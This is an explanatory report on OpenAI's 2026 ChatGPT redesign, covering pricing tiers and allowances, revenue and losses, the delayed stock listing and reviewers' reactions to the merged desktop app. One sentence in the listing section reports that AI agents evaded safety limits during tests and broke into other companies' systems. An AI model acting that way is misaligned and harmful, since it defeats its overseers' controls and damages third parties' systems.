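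Pro 500 also offers Ultrafast, a mode that makes GPT-6 Astra respond sooner but uses the allowance eight times as fast, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. A subscriber whose allowance covers 80 similar tasks at normal speed would finish only 10 in Ultrafast before needing credits. Since the release of GPT-6.2 in November, Pro 200 has included Ultrafast too, but only for GPT-6.2 Sol in Codex.

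OpenAI does not promise a fixed number of tasks on any plan. It estimates that Plus users can send 5 to 45 local messages in five hours with GPT-6 Astra, 15 to 160 with GPT-6.1 Sol, and 350 to 3,000 with the small GPT-6 Luna. The bakery owner could sort invoices with Luna and save Astra for a loan application. Because the estimates are so wide, she would need to try a few of her own tasks to find out whether $20 is enough.

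### How the allowances changed from July to October

In July, subscribers could not easily tell how much usage they had bought. Seawork's *Codex Pricing (2026)*, a vendor's guide, describes some who reached their weekly limit after one demanding task and others who wondered whether OpenAI had removed the five-hour limit or only hidden it. Morph reports that the five-hour limit on Plus returned on 25 August.

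The estimated message allowance for Plus also changed with the models. Seawork gives a summer range of 15 to 90 messages in five hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. The later range for GPT-6.1 Sol has the same minimum but a much higher maximum. People with short tasks gained the most, while those who gave the agent large jobs might have noticed no difference.

In September, OpenAI made up for a delay in releasing GPT-6 Astra by giving eligible subscribers two free resets of their limits, which they could save for later. A few days later, it reset everyone's limits automatically. The resets let people try an expensive model without paying more, and some presumably got used to it.

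On 29 September OpenAI introduced Pro 500 and reopened Pro 200 to new subscribers. It also emailed existing Pro 200 subscribers to say it would cut their allowance but keep the price at $200. A month later it cancelled the cut. Subscribers who still had the higher allowance kept it, and OpenAI doubled the lower allowance to match.

OpenAI also doubled the Pro 100 and Pro 500 allowances that day and raised the one for Business Premium, but left Plus unchanged. If Pro 100 still had five times the Plus allowance before the change, it now has 10 times as much for five times the price. That makes Pro 100, the first step up from Plus, more attractive to subscribers who keep using up their allowance, although $100 a month is still a lot for most people.

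### How businesses control their spending

A company's bill can grow much faster than its headcount. OpenAI estimates that Codex costs an average of $100 to $200 per developer per month, five to 10 times the price of a Business standard seat. Once included usage runs out, a Business workspace can continue on shared credits. Enterprise and Edu workspaces on flexible pricing have no fixed usage limits, so an administrator has to set the spending limit.

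In June OpenAI let administrators set monthly credit limits for the whole workspace, for groups and for individual users, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu release notes* (2026). Under the system described in the July Work announcement, an administrator sets a default limit, raises it for groups or people who need more, and reviews requests for additional credits, in which employees must describe the project and give a reason.

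For example, a firm with 200 employees could limit each of its 10 engineers to 5,000 credits a month and everyone else to 500. At four cents a credit, it would spend at most $5,800 a month, with $2,000 for the engineers and $3,800 for the other 190 employees. If one engineer needs more credits for a product launch, the administrator can raise that person's limit without raising the limits for the other nine.

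Such controls reduce what OpenAI can earn from careless customers, but they probably help it win cautious ones, because a finance department is more likely to approve an agent if it knows the largest possible bill. Finance chief Sarah Friar told shareholders in August that business customers had moved from "tokenmaxxing", or letting staff run up open-ended AI bills, to considering "cost per unit of intelligence", according to TNW's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*.

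OpenAI also sells Codex-only seats, which have no monthly fee but use credits starting with the first task, so a company can try the agent with a few programmers before buying full subscriptions. In the spring, OpenAI offered eligible workspaces $100 in credits for each new Codex-only user, up to $500 per team.

OpenAI charges business customers the standard rate for Fast mode on supported models until 31 December. After that, Fast mode will normally cost twice as many credits, so the credit part of a team's bill could double for the same work if it leaves Fast mode on.

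### Advertising for people who do not subscribe

OpenAI can earn advertising revenue even from people who may need an agent only once, such as a bakery owner comparing her invoices. In *Introducing ChatGPT Go*, OpenAI announced plans to test ads in the United States on the Free and Go plans and said that Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise would have none. Testing began in February, and by August advertising revenue was approaching $1 billion a year, according to TNW.

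That was only about 2.5% of OpenAI's annualised revenue at the time, or roughly $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's weekly users, though many of them did not see ads. A Plus subscriber pays $240 a year.

New subscriptions could add more revenue than advertising does now, even if few users upgrade. If one in 100 of the 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported early in 2026 switched from Free to Plus, they would pay $180 million a month, more than twice what ads were bringing in. The real figure would be lower because of taxes, app-store fees and cheaper plans in some countries, and OpenAI would also have to pay for the extra agent work.

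Ads suit Chat better than Work, because someone asking which stand mixer to buy is looking at the screen and may be ready to spend money, while someone who leaves an agent to sort invoices may be away from the computer. Unlimited free chats also give OpenAI more chances to show ads. Go subscribers pay $8 a month and may still see ads.

### The business share of revenue

OpenAI's business customers, who numbered about 2 million, brought in roughly 40% of its revenue in June, according to the Financial Times, and the company expected their share to reach 50% by the end of 2026. The newspaper also reported that most Codex users paid. Many were programmers who could earn back the subscription price through their work, so people who use ChatGPT for recipes and homework are unlikely to pay at the same rate.

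Consumer revenue can grow even as businesses account for a larger share of the total. If monthly revenue rose from $2 billion to $3 billion while the business share went from 40% to 50%, consumer revenue would still rise from $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | $0.8 billion | $1.5 billion | 87.5% |
| Consumer | $1.2 billion | $1.5 billion | 25% |
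| Total | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion | 50% |

Businesses provide $700 million of the additional $1 billion, but consumers also spend more. Businesses' share of revenue could also reach 50% if consumer revenue stayed at $1.2 billion and business revenue rose to match it, but total revenue would then be only $2.4 billion. Investors therefore need the growth rates of business and consumer revenue as well as the share.

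Businesses accounted for more than half of OpenAI's revenue by August, up from 40% at the start of the year, according to Friar. TNW reported that July revenue was 20% higher than June's, "with business customers up 32%". If the 32% refers to revenue from businesses, growth at those rates would raise a 45% business share to 49.5% in one month.

Brockman said on 4 November that businesses provided more than half of OpenAI's revenue, according to *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) dated this change to the third quarter and attributed it to coding agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work.

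Friar and board chair Bret Taylor had given employees a similar explanation in July, according to Quartz (2026). The timing is consistent with this explanation, but OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Work on the same day. Some companies use OpenAI's models in their own software without using ChatGPT, so a better and cheaper model could have raised business revenue even without the redesign.

OpenAI (2026) also counted more than 2 million business customers in August, twice as many as a year earlier. In the spring it had reported more than 9 million paying business users. The two figures suggest an average of four or five paying users per business, so many of these customers are probably small teams. The user count and the figure of more than 50 million consumer subscribers both predate the redesign, so neither measures how many people have subscribed because of Work.

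### Does OpenAI sell agent work at a loss?

Generous allowances can attract customers who cost OpenAI more than they pay. Suppose a Plus subscriber's weekly limit lets her send 50 average messages with GPT-6.1 Sol in each of 10 five-hour windows during a month. On one of OpenAI's older business rate cards, such a message averages about four credits, or 16 cents. Her 500 messages would cost $80 if she paid in credits, but she pays $20 for the month. OpenAI loses money on her if serving those messages costs more than a quarter of the credit price.

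Subscribers who seldom use their allowance can offset the cost of those who use it heavily. But the redesign encourages everyone to give ChatGPT more work, including people who used to pay $20 a month for a few chats a day. If they start using agents regularly and stay on Plus, OpenAI's costs rise without any increase in revenue from them. OpenAI also pays for some agent work that it does not count toward the allowance, such as its automatic reviewer's safety checks and the first month of dots.

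Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* that the company as a whole was losing money in August. This doesn't show whether Work loses money, because OpenAI also spends heavily on research and training new models.

Friar's remarks to shareholders are the closest OpenAI has come to an answer. She pointed to recent price cuts and said the newest model was 54% more efficient at agentic coding. If each task takes less computing, OpenAI can offer a larger allowance at the same cost. Prices on the rate card have fallen since then. The 50-step task would cost about 22 credits with GPT-5.6 Sol and eight with GPT-6.2 Sol, a drop of 64%, even if both models used the same number of tokens.

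Lower prices help OpenAI only if its costs also fall and customers use the agents more. After a 64% price cut, a company that pays by credit has to run nearly three times as many tasks to spend the same amount. Some companies will, because cheaper agents make more jobs worth automating, but others will do the same work and spend less, as one would expect from Friar's phrase "cost per unit of intelligence".

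Cheaper models may have let OpenAI afford the larger Pro allowances in October, or it may have accepted lower margins to keep its heaviest users from moving to Anthropic. It is unclear which, because the rate cards list prices but not costs. If OpenAI registered its shares for public sale, it would have to report what it spends to serve its customers, though it might not report spending on Work separately.

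## The planned stock market listing

Until a listing forces OpenAI to publish its costs, outsiders rely on investor documents that reach journalists. These showed a gross margin of 39% for the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a service, so OpenAI as a whole earned more from its products than they cost to run. But this average predates the redesign and could hide losses on subscribers who use agents heavily.

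### Why a listing affects the product

A listing, or initial public offering (IPO), lets the public buy a company's shares for the first time. OpenAI has so far raised money from private investors, who negotiate with it directly. After a listing, it would report its results every quarter, and its share price could fall the same day if the results disappointed investors.

Fund managers would compare those results with other companies', looking at how fast revenue is growing, how much of it is left after costs, and whether customers will keep paying. The old ChatGPT was weak on the last two, because most users paid nothing and a $20 subscriber could cancel at the end of the month. A business that has built an agent into its monthly accounting is less likely to leave, which makes next year's revenue easier to predict.

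By June, private investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion and its rival Anthropic at $965 billion, according to *OpenAI makes move to go public one week after rival Anthropic*. Based on second-quarter revenue multiplied by four, OpenAI was valued at about 32 times its annual revenue and Anthropic at about 21 times. OpenAI had the higher multiple even though its revenue grew 18% that quarter and Anthropic's grew 144%. Investors usually pay a higher multiple for the faster-growing company.

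Dina (2026) points out in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that the two companies count revenue differently. Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a partner sold $100 of access and kept $20, Anthropic would record $100 and OpenAI might record $80. This makes Anthropic look larger, but it can't explain such a wide gap in growth.

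### OpenAI's losses and commitments

Reports gave OpenAI's valuation in mid-2026 as either $852 billion or $730 billion. Both figures come from the March funding round, in which investors committed $122 billion. The higher figure includes that money and the lower one excludes it.

Published losses vary even more. For the first quarter of 2026 alone, four figures are possible.

| Measure | What it counts | Amount |
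|---|---|---|
| Net loss | All losses, including changes in the value of investors' rights | $21.3 billion |
| Operating loss | Running costs minus revenue, including staff pay in shares | $9.3 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | The same, without pay in shares | About $7.0 billion |
| Cash burn | Cash spent beyond what came in from the business | $3.7 billion |

The net loss is so large because it includes a $12.4 billion non-cash charge from revaluing investors' rights. Operating losses are more useful for judging the business. The next table takes its third-quarter operating loss from Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026) and its other figures from Dina and from CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

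| 2026 | OpenAI revenue | Operating loss | Adjusted operating loss | Anthropic revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $5.7 billion | $9.3 billion | About $7.0 billion | $4.7 billion |
| April to June | $6.7 billion | $12.3 billion | $10.1 billion | $11.5 billion |
| July to September | $10.0 billion | $13.5 billion | $10.9 billion | $17.0 billion |

On the adjusted measure, OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third. Its total loss still grew because revenue rose by $3.3 billion while costs rose by about $4.1 billion, or $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. Some of the extra spending went on research and future models, which may bring in revenue later. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million.

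OpenAI has also promised to spend far more on computing than it earns. Quartz put OpenAI's infrastructure commitment at roughly $600 billion through 2030. In November 2025, Altman had put the total at about $1.4 trillion over eight years in a post on X. Spread evenly, that would be $875 billion over five years, so the shorter period explains only part of the difference unless OpenAI planned to spend most of the money after 2030.

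Neither total is due today, and the losses above don't include them. If OpenAI spreads the spending over 2026 to 2030, even the smaller total averages $120 billion a year, more than three times the revenue it expects this year. CBINEWS reports that OpenAI signed its computing contracts on the assumption that annual revenue would soon reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Advertising and $20 subscriptions are unlikely to bring in that much soon, so OpenAI has a strong financial reason to sell agents to businesses, whether or not it lists.

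### How the date slipped

In late 2025, finance chief Sarah Friar said OpenAI was not pursuing a listing. By June 2026, the company had hired bankers and lawyers and was aiming to list in the third or fourth quarter, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*. These preparations support the Financial Times's 7 June description of the ChatGPT overhaul as coming ahead of a planned listing.

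Anthropic announced a confidential filing on 1 June. OpenAI followed on 8 June with a confidential S-1, which lets the securities regulator review a company's plans and accounts before the public sees them. The filing gave OpenAI the option to list without committing it to a date. OpenAI wrote in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that it announced the filing only because it expected a leak. It added that a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company.

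PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026) reported on 10 June that Altman had told employees he expected OpenAI to go public "within the next year". That timeline allowed for a listing as late as June 2027.

On 25 June the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning toward listing in 2027. Its advisers had offered Altman a choice between waiting for a valuation of $1 trillion and listing sooner at a lower one, and he had called anything below $1 trillion a nonstarter. His target was 37% above the $730 billion valuation that Quartz used for comparison, but only 17% above the $852 billion valuation that includes the March funding.

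The advisers were worried about SpaceX, which had just raised more than $85 billion in the largest listing ever. Its shares had since fallen 24% from their peak. Technology stocks were generally volatile, and the advisers doubted that small investors would be enthusiastic about OpenAI at Altman's price.

The Japanese investment company SoftBank suffered most from the news. Its shares fell by as much as 13% in a day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to hold out for $1tn*. SoftBank expected to have invested about $65 billion in OpenAI by October and had taken out a $40 billion short-term loan to help pay for it. The loan is due in March 2027, so a listing later that spring would come too late to help repay it.

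In August, Friar told staff that OpenAI would be public in 2027, or sooner if it kept growing fast. She called the listing "another fundraise" and said the $122 billion from March gave the company flexibility (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). On 11 September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing. In an interview, he gave safety as the reason, saying OpenAI had to be free to make decisions that were not obviously good for its shareholders (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

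Altman's safety reason for waiting is believable. By August, OpenAI had paused work on some new models because agents had evaded safety limits during tests and broken into other companies' systems, and public shareholders might object to a longer pause. But in June, people involved in the discussions had given price and market conditions as reasons to wait. Those may also have mattered, since safety is an easier reason for a chief executive to give in public.

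### Where the listing stands in December

While it waited, OpenAI tried to raise more money privately. Its valuation in these talks rose during September and then fell.

| Date in 2026 | Valuation | What the figure was |
|---|---|---|
| March | $852 billion | The price investors agreed to, including their new money |
| June | $1 trillion | Altman's minimum for a listing |
| Mid-September | $1.2 trillion | An approach from investors |
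| Mid-September | At least $1.5 trillion | What OpenAI thought it was worth |
| Late September | At least $1.4 trillion | The target for a $30 billion private round |
| November | $1.25 trillion | The price of a smaller round |

The extra money from a private funding round could let OpenAI delay its listing by one or two quarters, according to a person quoted in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). But investors showed less interest than OpenAI had hoped, and it cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion.

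On 1 December the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion, given investors more time, and now planned to list in the first half of 2027. In November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) had cited a higher figure from CNBC. The difference may be money investors had promised but not yet paid.

Anthropic's listing made the round harder to sell. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and it raised more than $100 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, although early expectations had been closer to $2 trillion. Anthropic sold its shares at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI was asking private investors to pay 31 times, though it had far larger losses and they would have no public market where they could sell their shares. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have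 to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless the mood improved, Faisal reports.

OpenAI's best argument is its recent growth. Its revenue rose almost 50% in the third quarter, reaching an annualised rate of about $50 billion by the end of September. Anthropic's revenue grew about 47%, so the gap in growth rates closed, at least for that quarter.

The company's forecasts are harder to rely on. It has told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. It took in $22.4 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, which leaves $12.6 billion for the fourth. At its annual rate of $50 billion, OpenAI takes in $12.5 billion a quarter, so it can reach this year's forecast with almost no growth after September. Next year's forecast is harder to reach because revenue would have to triple. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the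 $50 billion rate was $20 billion below what OpenAI had told investors a month earlier.

OpenAI also needs cash sooner than Friar's remarks in August suggested. It could burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to figures from The Information cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Ran Through $3.7 Billion in Q1 2026* reports that the company held $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, up from $40 billion in December. If the forecast measures cash burn the same way as the $3.7 billion first-quarter figure, OpenAI would burn about $81 billion between April 2026 and the end of 2027, more than it held at the end of March.

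OpenAI will not necessarily run out of cash. Its cash rose by $33 billion in the first quarter even though it burned $3.7 billion, so it had received roughly $37 billion of new money by the end of March. This was less than a third of the $122 billion that investors committed that month, and some of the rest was probably still to come. OpenAI can also borrow. But a listing in the first half of 2027 would now help meet its need for money, as well as let early investors sell their shares.

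Brockman said in November that OpenAI expected to be ready for a listing in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). To list, OpenAI also has to find buyers at a price Altman will accept.

### Did the listing drive the overhaul?

Jenny Xiao, the investor quoted in the Financial Times report, argued most directly that the planned listing influenced the overhaul. The Decoder's account supports her. After Friar's denial in late 2025, OpenAI cut side projects and built a sales team around Codex. The Decoder sees Codex's growth as part of Altman's pitch to investors for a $1 trillion valuation.

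The order of events fits her explanation less well. Altman's "code red" of December 2025 and Simo's March memo came months before the S-1. OpenAI may have been privately preparing to list by then, but it already had enough reason to change. CBINEWS attributes the change of strategy to slower growth at ChatGPT and the success of Claude Code.

The Financial Times' sources also described more than one motive for the redesign. OpenAI employees and executives talked about the promise of agents, while Xiao, an outside investor, linked the redesign to a listing.

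Closing the video app Sora seems to have served OpenAI's practical motive more than its financial one. Sora reportedly lost $1 million a day, or about $90 million a quarter, which was about 1% of OpenAI's operating loss in the first quarter. Closing it therefore did very little to improve the accounts that a future shareholder would read, but it did free computing power, as OpenAI said it would.

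The releases that followed the delay prove little either way, because ChatGPT Work was nearly finished when the New York Times published its report, and OpenAI had presumably been building dots for months before Altman ruled out a listing in 2026.

OpenAI's pricing decisions are more revealing. In the autumn it didn't count dots toward subscribers' allowances for a month, cancelled a planned cut to one Pro plan and enlarged the others. These changes make more sense for a company trying to win customers from Anthropic, even at some cost to its margins, than for one trying to show better margins in the next few months.

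OpenAI still needed investors' money after it postponed the listing planned for 2026. It completed its $122 billion round in the same month as Simo's memo, and on 30 September, the day after it introduced dots, *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round* (Rao, 2026) reported that it was seeking more. Private investors compare it with Anthropic too. OpenAI would probably have combined ChatGPT and Codex without any plan to list, because it was losing business customers and was short of computing power. Its need for outside money, which began before the listing plan, made the change more urgent.

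## How users and reviewers received the redesign

The desktop app OpenAI released on 9 July 2026 put Work and Codex at the front and ordinary conversation in a small floating window. Siegler wrote in *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT ChatGPT Again* that it all "felt a bit rushed out the door". The best-known critics wrote mainly about the layout and the loss of the old Mac app, and said little about how well the agent worked.

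### Where the chats went

In *OpenAI Shuffles ChatGPT Apps, Kills Atlas Browser, Improves Voice*, Adam Engst, who publishes the long-running Mac newsletter TidBITS, wrote that Chat was an overlay that floated on top of Work and Codex rather than a mode like them. He asked why OpenAI had not made Chat the default, since every ChatGPT user chats, relatively few used Codex, and Work was too new to have any users.

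Steve Troughton-Smith, who develops apps for Apple devices, was angrier. Tsai (2026), in *ChatGPT Work and ChatGPT Classic*, quotes his complaint that chat was now "squirreled away in a sub section of a sub pane". Troughton-Smith also used Codex, and he resented an update that renamed it ChatGPT. He predicted, without usage figures, that the change would "decimate casual ChatGPT desktop usage". His description of the layout matches what Engst found when testing the app.

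Other users could not find their old work. TechRadar's *‘Christ almighty, this is so bad’* reports that the new app showed only the five most recent conversations and put the rest behind further clicks. Its reviewer often returned to earlier conversations to add details. His projects, including material for a small-claims case, had disappeared, and so had his custom GPTs. The article quotes a Reddit user who called projects and custom GPTs "the heart of why I use that app". This evidence comes from one reviewer and a few comments, but OpenAI in effect confirmed the main point a week later when it put conversations and projects back in the sidebar.

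Some people also had trouble returning to the old app. When John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, ran the new installer, it moved his old app to the Trash and left him without ChatGPT Classic. Engst got Classic on one of his Macs, but macOS would not open it and then identified it as malware. One of his readers eventually found a working copy in the Trash.

### Chats, tasks and projects

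Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, found the redesign confusing. "What is the difference between a project, a task and a chat?" he asked. He also wondered why selecting "plugins" brought up templates, and whether he could finish the setup without using Slack or Google Drive. This was one person's experience rather than a usability test, but Evans studies technology products for a living, so a casual user would probably have done no better.

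Federico Viticci, the founder of the Apple site MacStories, thought OpenAI's existing iPhone app made more sense than the new Mac layout. He gave Anthropic slightly more credit for its first attempt at a combined app. But he thought both companies had the same difficulty, which he called "the new UX [user experience] hell", because they asked users to distinguish between a normal chat, an agent connected to other services, and a coding agent with access to local files.

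Gruber blamed OpenAI's management, writing that the app perfectly reflected a disorganised company. This is possible, since OpenAI had reorganised its product teams only two months before the launch. But he inferred it from the look of the app, and a well-organised company can also design a confusing menu.

### A larger app in place of a native one

OpenAI had built the old Mac app with Apple's programming tools, so it looked and behaved like other Mac software. The new one uses Electron, a framework for building one app with web technology that runs on several operating systems. Each Electron app includes its own copy of a browser engine, which makes the app much larger.

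Engst measured the old app at 159 MB and the new one at 1.45 GB, about nine times as large. The previous Codex app took up 724 MB, and he suspected that OpenAI had doubled that by adding code from Atlas.

The evidence that the new app was slow is weaker. Tony Arnold, another developer, called it "a slow, RAM hungry shell of a thing", and Siegler thought it used a lot of memory, but neither published timings. A large app does not necessarily run slowly, and some of the extra size comes from functions the old app lacked, such as the built-in browser.

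Days before the launch, Gruber had praised the native app's ability to attach to a document open in another Mac app and follow changes as the user typed. Troughton-Smith partly blamed Apple for the switch, arguing that other companies have little reason to invest in native desktop apps if Apple gives no clear guidance on how to build them.

For people coming from Codex the change was smaller, because their app had used Electron all along.

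### Favourable reviews, and what online posts can show

Reviewers who liked the July release mostly praised what it could do. Willison liked the agent's power and Voorhees liked its browser, though both also found faults.

Engst decided to ignore the new desktop app for everyday chats, but he liked the voice mode that OpenAI had introduced a day earlier. He discussed his running injuries with it, a subject he knows well, and found the answers accurate and useful. Another time, he spent an hour during a ride talking through ideas for an article, interrupting whenever he had a new thought, and got a coherent outline at the end. As a Pro subscriber, he used the full model, and he suspected that the smaller one for free users would not do as well.

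Siegler considered the website, which already offered Chat and Work as two tabs, far better than the Mac app. He also thought OpenAI might be right about agents but too early, and compared the launch with Netflix's attempt in 2011 to split off its DVD business while millions of customers still wanted DVDs by post.

These reactions don't measure what most users thought. Engst put ChatGPT's active users at about 1.1 billion, so even 10,000 people posting complaints would be one user in 110,000. Satisfied users and those who haven't noticed a change have little reason to post. The critics also included many long-time Mac enthusiasts, who care more than most people about native software. Anyone who used ChatGPT only on a phone or the website never saw the floating window.

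Even a few complaints can show that conversations and projects were missing from the app, but the posts are much weaker evidence of whether a typical user minded the extra gigabyte.

### The corrections of 16 July

OpenAI revised the app after a week. Sottiaux announced the changes in a post and admitted that the first version was not quite right.

| Complaint | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| Chat was in a floating window | The app opens on a message box, with Work as a second tab |
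| Conversations and projects were missing | Both appear in the sidebar |
| History differed between devices | Chat and cloud Work history syncs across web, phone and desktop |
| Work and Codex had replaced ChatGPT as the main choices | Users choose ChatGPT or Codex, then Chat or Work within ChatGPT |
| Classic was hard to get back | OpenAI offers a supported way to install it |
| The app was large and not native | No change |

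Siegler credited OpenAI with acting quickly and was pleased that temporary chats, which stay out of the user's history, had also returned. He still found the app bloated and missed the new voice model, which had not yet reached the desktop. He wondered why nobody had noticed such obvious faults before the launch. He thought OpenAI had missed them because it was too intent on copying Claude's desktop app, though it had failed to copy the way that app opens in chat.

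Gruber thought Siegler was too generous. In his view, restoring chat to an app called ChatGPT was the least OpenAI could do, and the app was still a 1.5 GB "Electron monstrosity". He also found a new fault in the old app. Its "Install Update" button only quit the program for anyone who had ever installed the new ChatGPT. On Daring Fireball, he compared the episode unfavourably with New Coke, the 1985 recipe that Coca-Cola had to follow with "Coke Classic".

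He proposed restoring the old names, so that ChatGPT would be ChatGPT again and the coding app could be "ChatGPT Codex". That would have ended much of the confusion over which app was which, with almost no effort. But it would also have left most ChatGPT users without an agent on their desktops unless they went looking for one, which was the situation OpenAI wanted to change.

After the update, a commenter on Engst's article wrote that the corrected app was "better" while "still being confusing", which is probably a fair verdict.

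### The end of ChatGPT Classic

Dissatisfied users had Classic as an alternative for less than seven months. In early November, people who opened it began to see a notice that it would stop working on 30 January 2027. In the notice, OpenAI asked them to move to the new app and promised that all their conversations would be there.

By then Classic was already becoming less reliable as OpenAI tied new models to features found only in the new app, such as control over how much a model reasons, according to 凤凰网's *ChatGPT Classic应用将于2027年1月30日停用，OpenAI将合并Chat和Work标签页* (2026).

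OpenAI was slow to update its guidance after the decision. In late November, more than three weeks after the notice appeared, it was still telling users on its help page that they could keep using Classic and that it would continue to receive model updates, with no mention of a closing date. A company that relied on the page when planning its staff's software could have been unprepared in January.

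People who want ordinary ChatGPT without the larger app can still use the website. Engst suggests opening it in Safari and choosing "Add to Dock", which gives it its own icon and window. This takes up almost no space, but it is still a web page, so it won't satisfy those who valued Classic as Mac software.

### Merging Chat and Work

Brockman answered the critics in a late July interview with the journalist Joanna Stern. Mendes (2026) reported in *OpenAI president admits new ChatGPT desktop app is ‘kind of a mess’* that Brockman also discussed plans for an interface without tabs. According to 智东西's *OpenAI总裁放出狠话* (2026), he called the existing design a transition toward the goal of "zero tabs" and said the Work tab might merge into ChatGPT by the end of the year.

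InternetUA's *OpenAI змінить ChatGPT після хвилі критики користувачів* (2026) reports that OpenAI first wanted to launch without tabs, then chose to change the app in stages and learn from users' responses. OpenAI may have planned it that way, but it launched the desktop redesign without a Chat tab and added one after a week of complaints, so the tab looks more like a fix than a planned stage.

In early November OpenAI told users by email that it would combine Chat and Work, starting with a small group. Users could explore an idea and then have ChatGPT carry it out in the same place, for example by building a website or presentation. Codex would "remain a separate experience" in the desktop app. On 24 November Sottiaux wrote on X that the merged version had begun to reach a small number of Pro subscribers.

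By early December OpenAI's documentation still treated the two as separate, and the company had about four weeks left to meet Brockman's goal.

This time, users objected to the usage limits more than the layout. Chat and Work had had separate allowances since July, but in the merged version they share one. *ChatGPT users may hit limits sooner as OpenAI merges Chat and Work* (Sunil, 2026) quotes a reply to Sottiaux accusing OpenAI of killing "the only feature that keeps ChatGPT sort of valuable as a subscription". Other subscribers feared getting less use of the advanced reasoning models for the same price, according to *OpenAI合并ChatGPT聊天与工作模式 两者共享使用额度* (凤凰网, 2026).

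An OpenAI spokesperson said most users would not reach their limits more often, but a small fraction of the heaviest users might. Conversations with Instant, the fastest setting, do not count toward the shared allowance and remain unlimited even after a subscriber has used it up. OpenAI planned to introduce the shared limits more widely in December.

Both the company and its critics could be right. For example, if a plan used to include 100 units of reasoning in Chat and 100 in Work, and now has a shared allowance of 150, someone who uses only Chat would have 50 more units, while someone who used all of both allowances would have 50 fewer.

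| Subscriber | Chat use | Work use | Under separate limits | Under the shared limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light user of both | 40 | 30 | Fits | Fits |
| Mostly Work | 20 | 120 | Runs out in Work | Fits |
| Heavy user of both | 95 | 90 | Fits | Runs out |

The second subscriber gains because they can now use their unused Chat capacity for Work. The third loses 35 units and has good reason to complain. The number of people in each position depends on the size of the shared allowance and how subscribers divide their time.

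Programmers may notice the change too, even though Codex keeps its own view. Erard (2026), in *ChatGPT copia a Claude con un cambio clave*, points out that heavy use of the merged Chat and Work could leave them with less of their allowance for Codex. Vaughan's routine of passing a job from Chat to Work to Codex would draw on the same allowance at every stage, unless the programmer used Instant for the first.

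### Tabs or one box

A tab makes the user decide what kind of help a request needs before ChatGPT has processed it. The choice is easy for "What is the capital of Peru?" and for "Build me a website", but many requests fall in between. Someone who asks why her electricity bill has doubled may need a two-sentence explanation or an analysis of a year of bills, and she may not know which until she sees the first answer.

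The tabs also became harder to tell apart as OpenAI added features. In September, it let users keep files from Box, Dropbox and SharePoint open beside a conversation in both Chat and Work. The choice of tab mattered because the models differed between them, but most people would not guess that from the names.

With a single box, the software has to determine what kind of help the user wants. Suppose a user who has connected her email and calendar types, "Sort out my dentist appointment." She may want to know when it is, have a message to the dentist drafted, or have the appointment moved to another day. If she had typed this in Work, ChatGPT could reasonably treat it as a request to act. In a merged view, it has only her wording and whatever information it has about her. A short clarifying question would take a few seconds and annoy her much less than losing an appointment she meant to keep.

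ChatGPT also has to judge how much effort a request needs. At OpenAI's business prices, twenty short questions would cost about 20 cents. If ChatGPT treated one of them as a 50-step agent task, the total would rise to about 51 cents. With a shared meter, that mistake uses up part of a subscriber's allowance. If ChatGPT makes the opposite mistake, she gets a quick answer to a question that needed research and may not realise that anything is missing.

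OpenAI shows eligible users their remaining Work allowance in the sidebar, but an estimate of how much a large task will use, shown before it starts, would help more. Cautious subscribers can also save their allowance by using the free Instant setting. This brings back some of the choice that the merger is supposed to remove, because users who no longer have to pick a tab must still decide whether a question is worth part of their allowance.

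Permissions are less of an obstacle to the merger than they first appear, because ChatGPT can ask for approval when it is about to act, such as by moving an appointment, whichever view the user is in. Choosing Work shows that the user wants something done, but it doesn't specify which message to send or which file to change, so it is a poor way to give consent. Chat could also use plugins before the merger. The merged version needs to make clear when a conversation has turned into action, since a user who thinks she is only discussing her calendar may approve a request without reading it.

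Gruber argues for separate products because he believes people want different tools. Apple, for example, makes iMovie for beginners and Final Cut Pro for professional editors. He thinks ChatGPT has a billion users, compared with a few million for Codex, because it is built around the single idea of chat. Siegler was drawn to the same solution, with a simple ChatGPT for consumers and a "Pro" version for everyone else.

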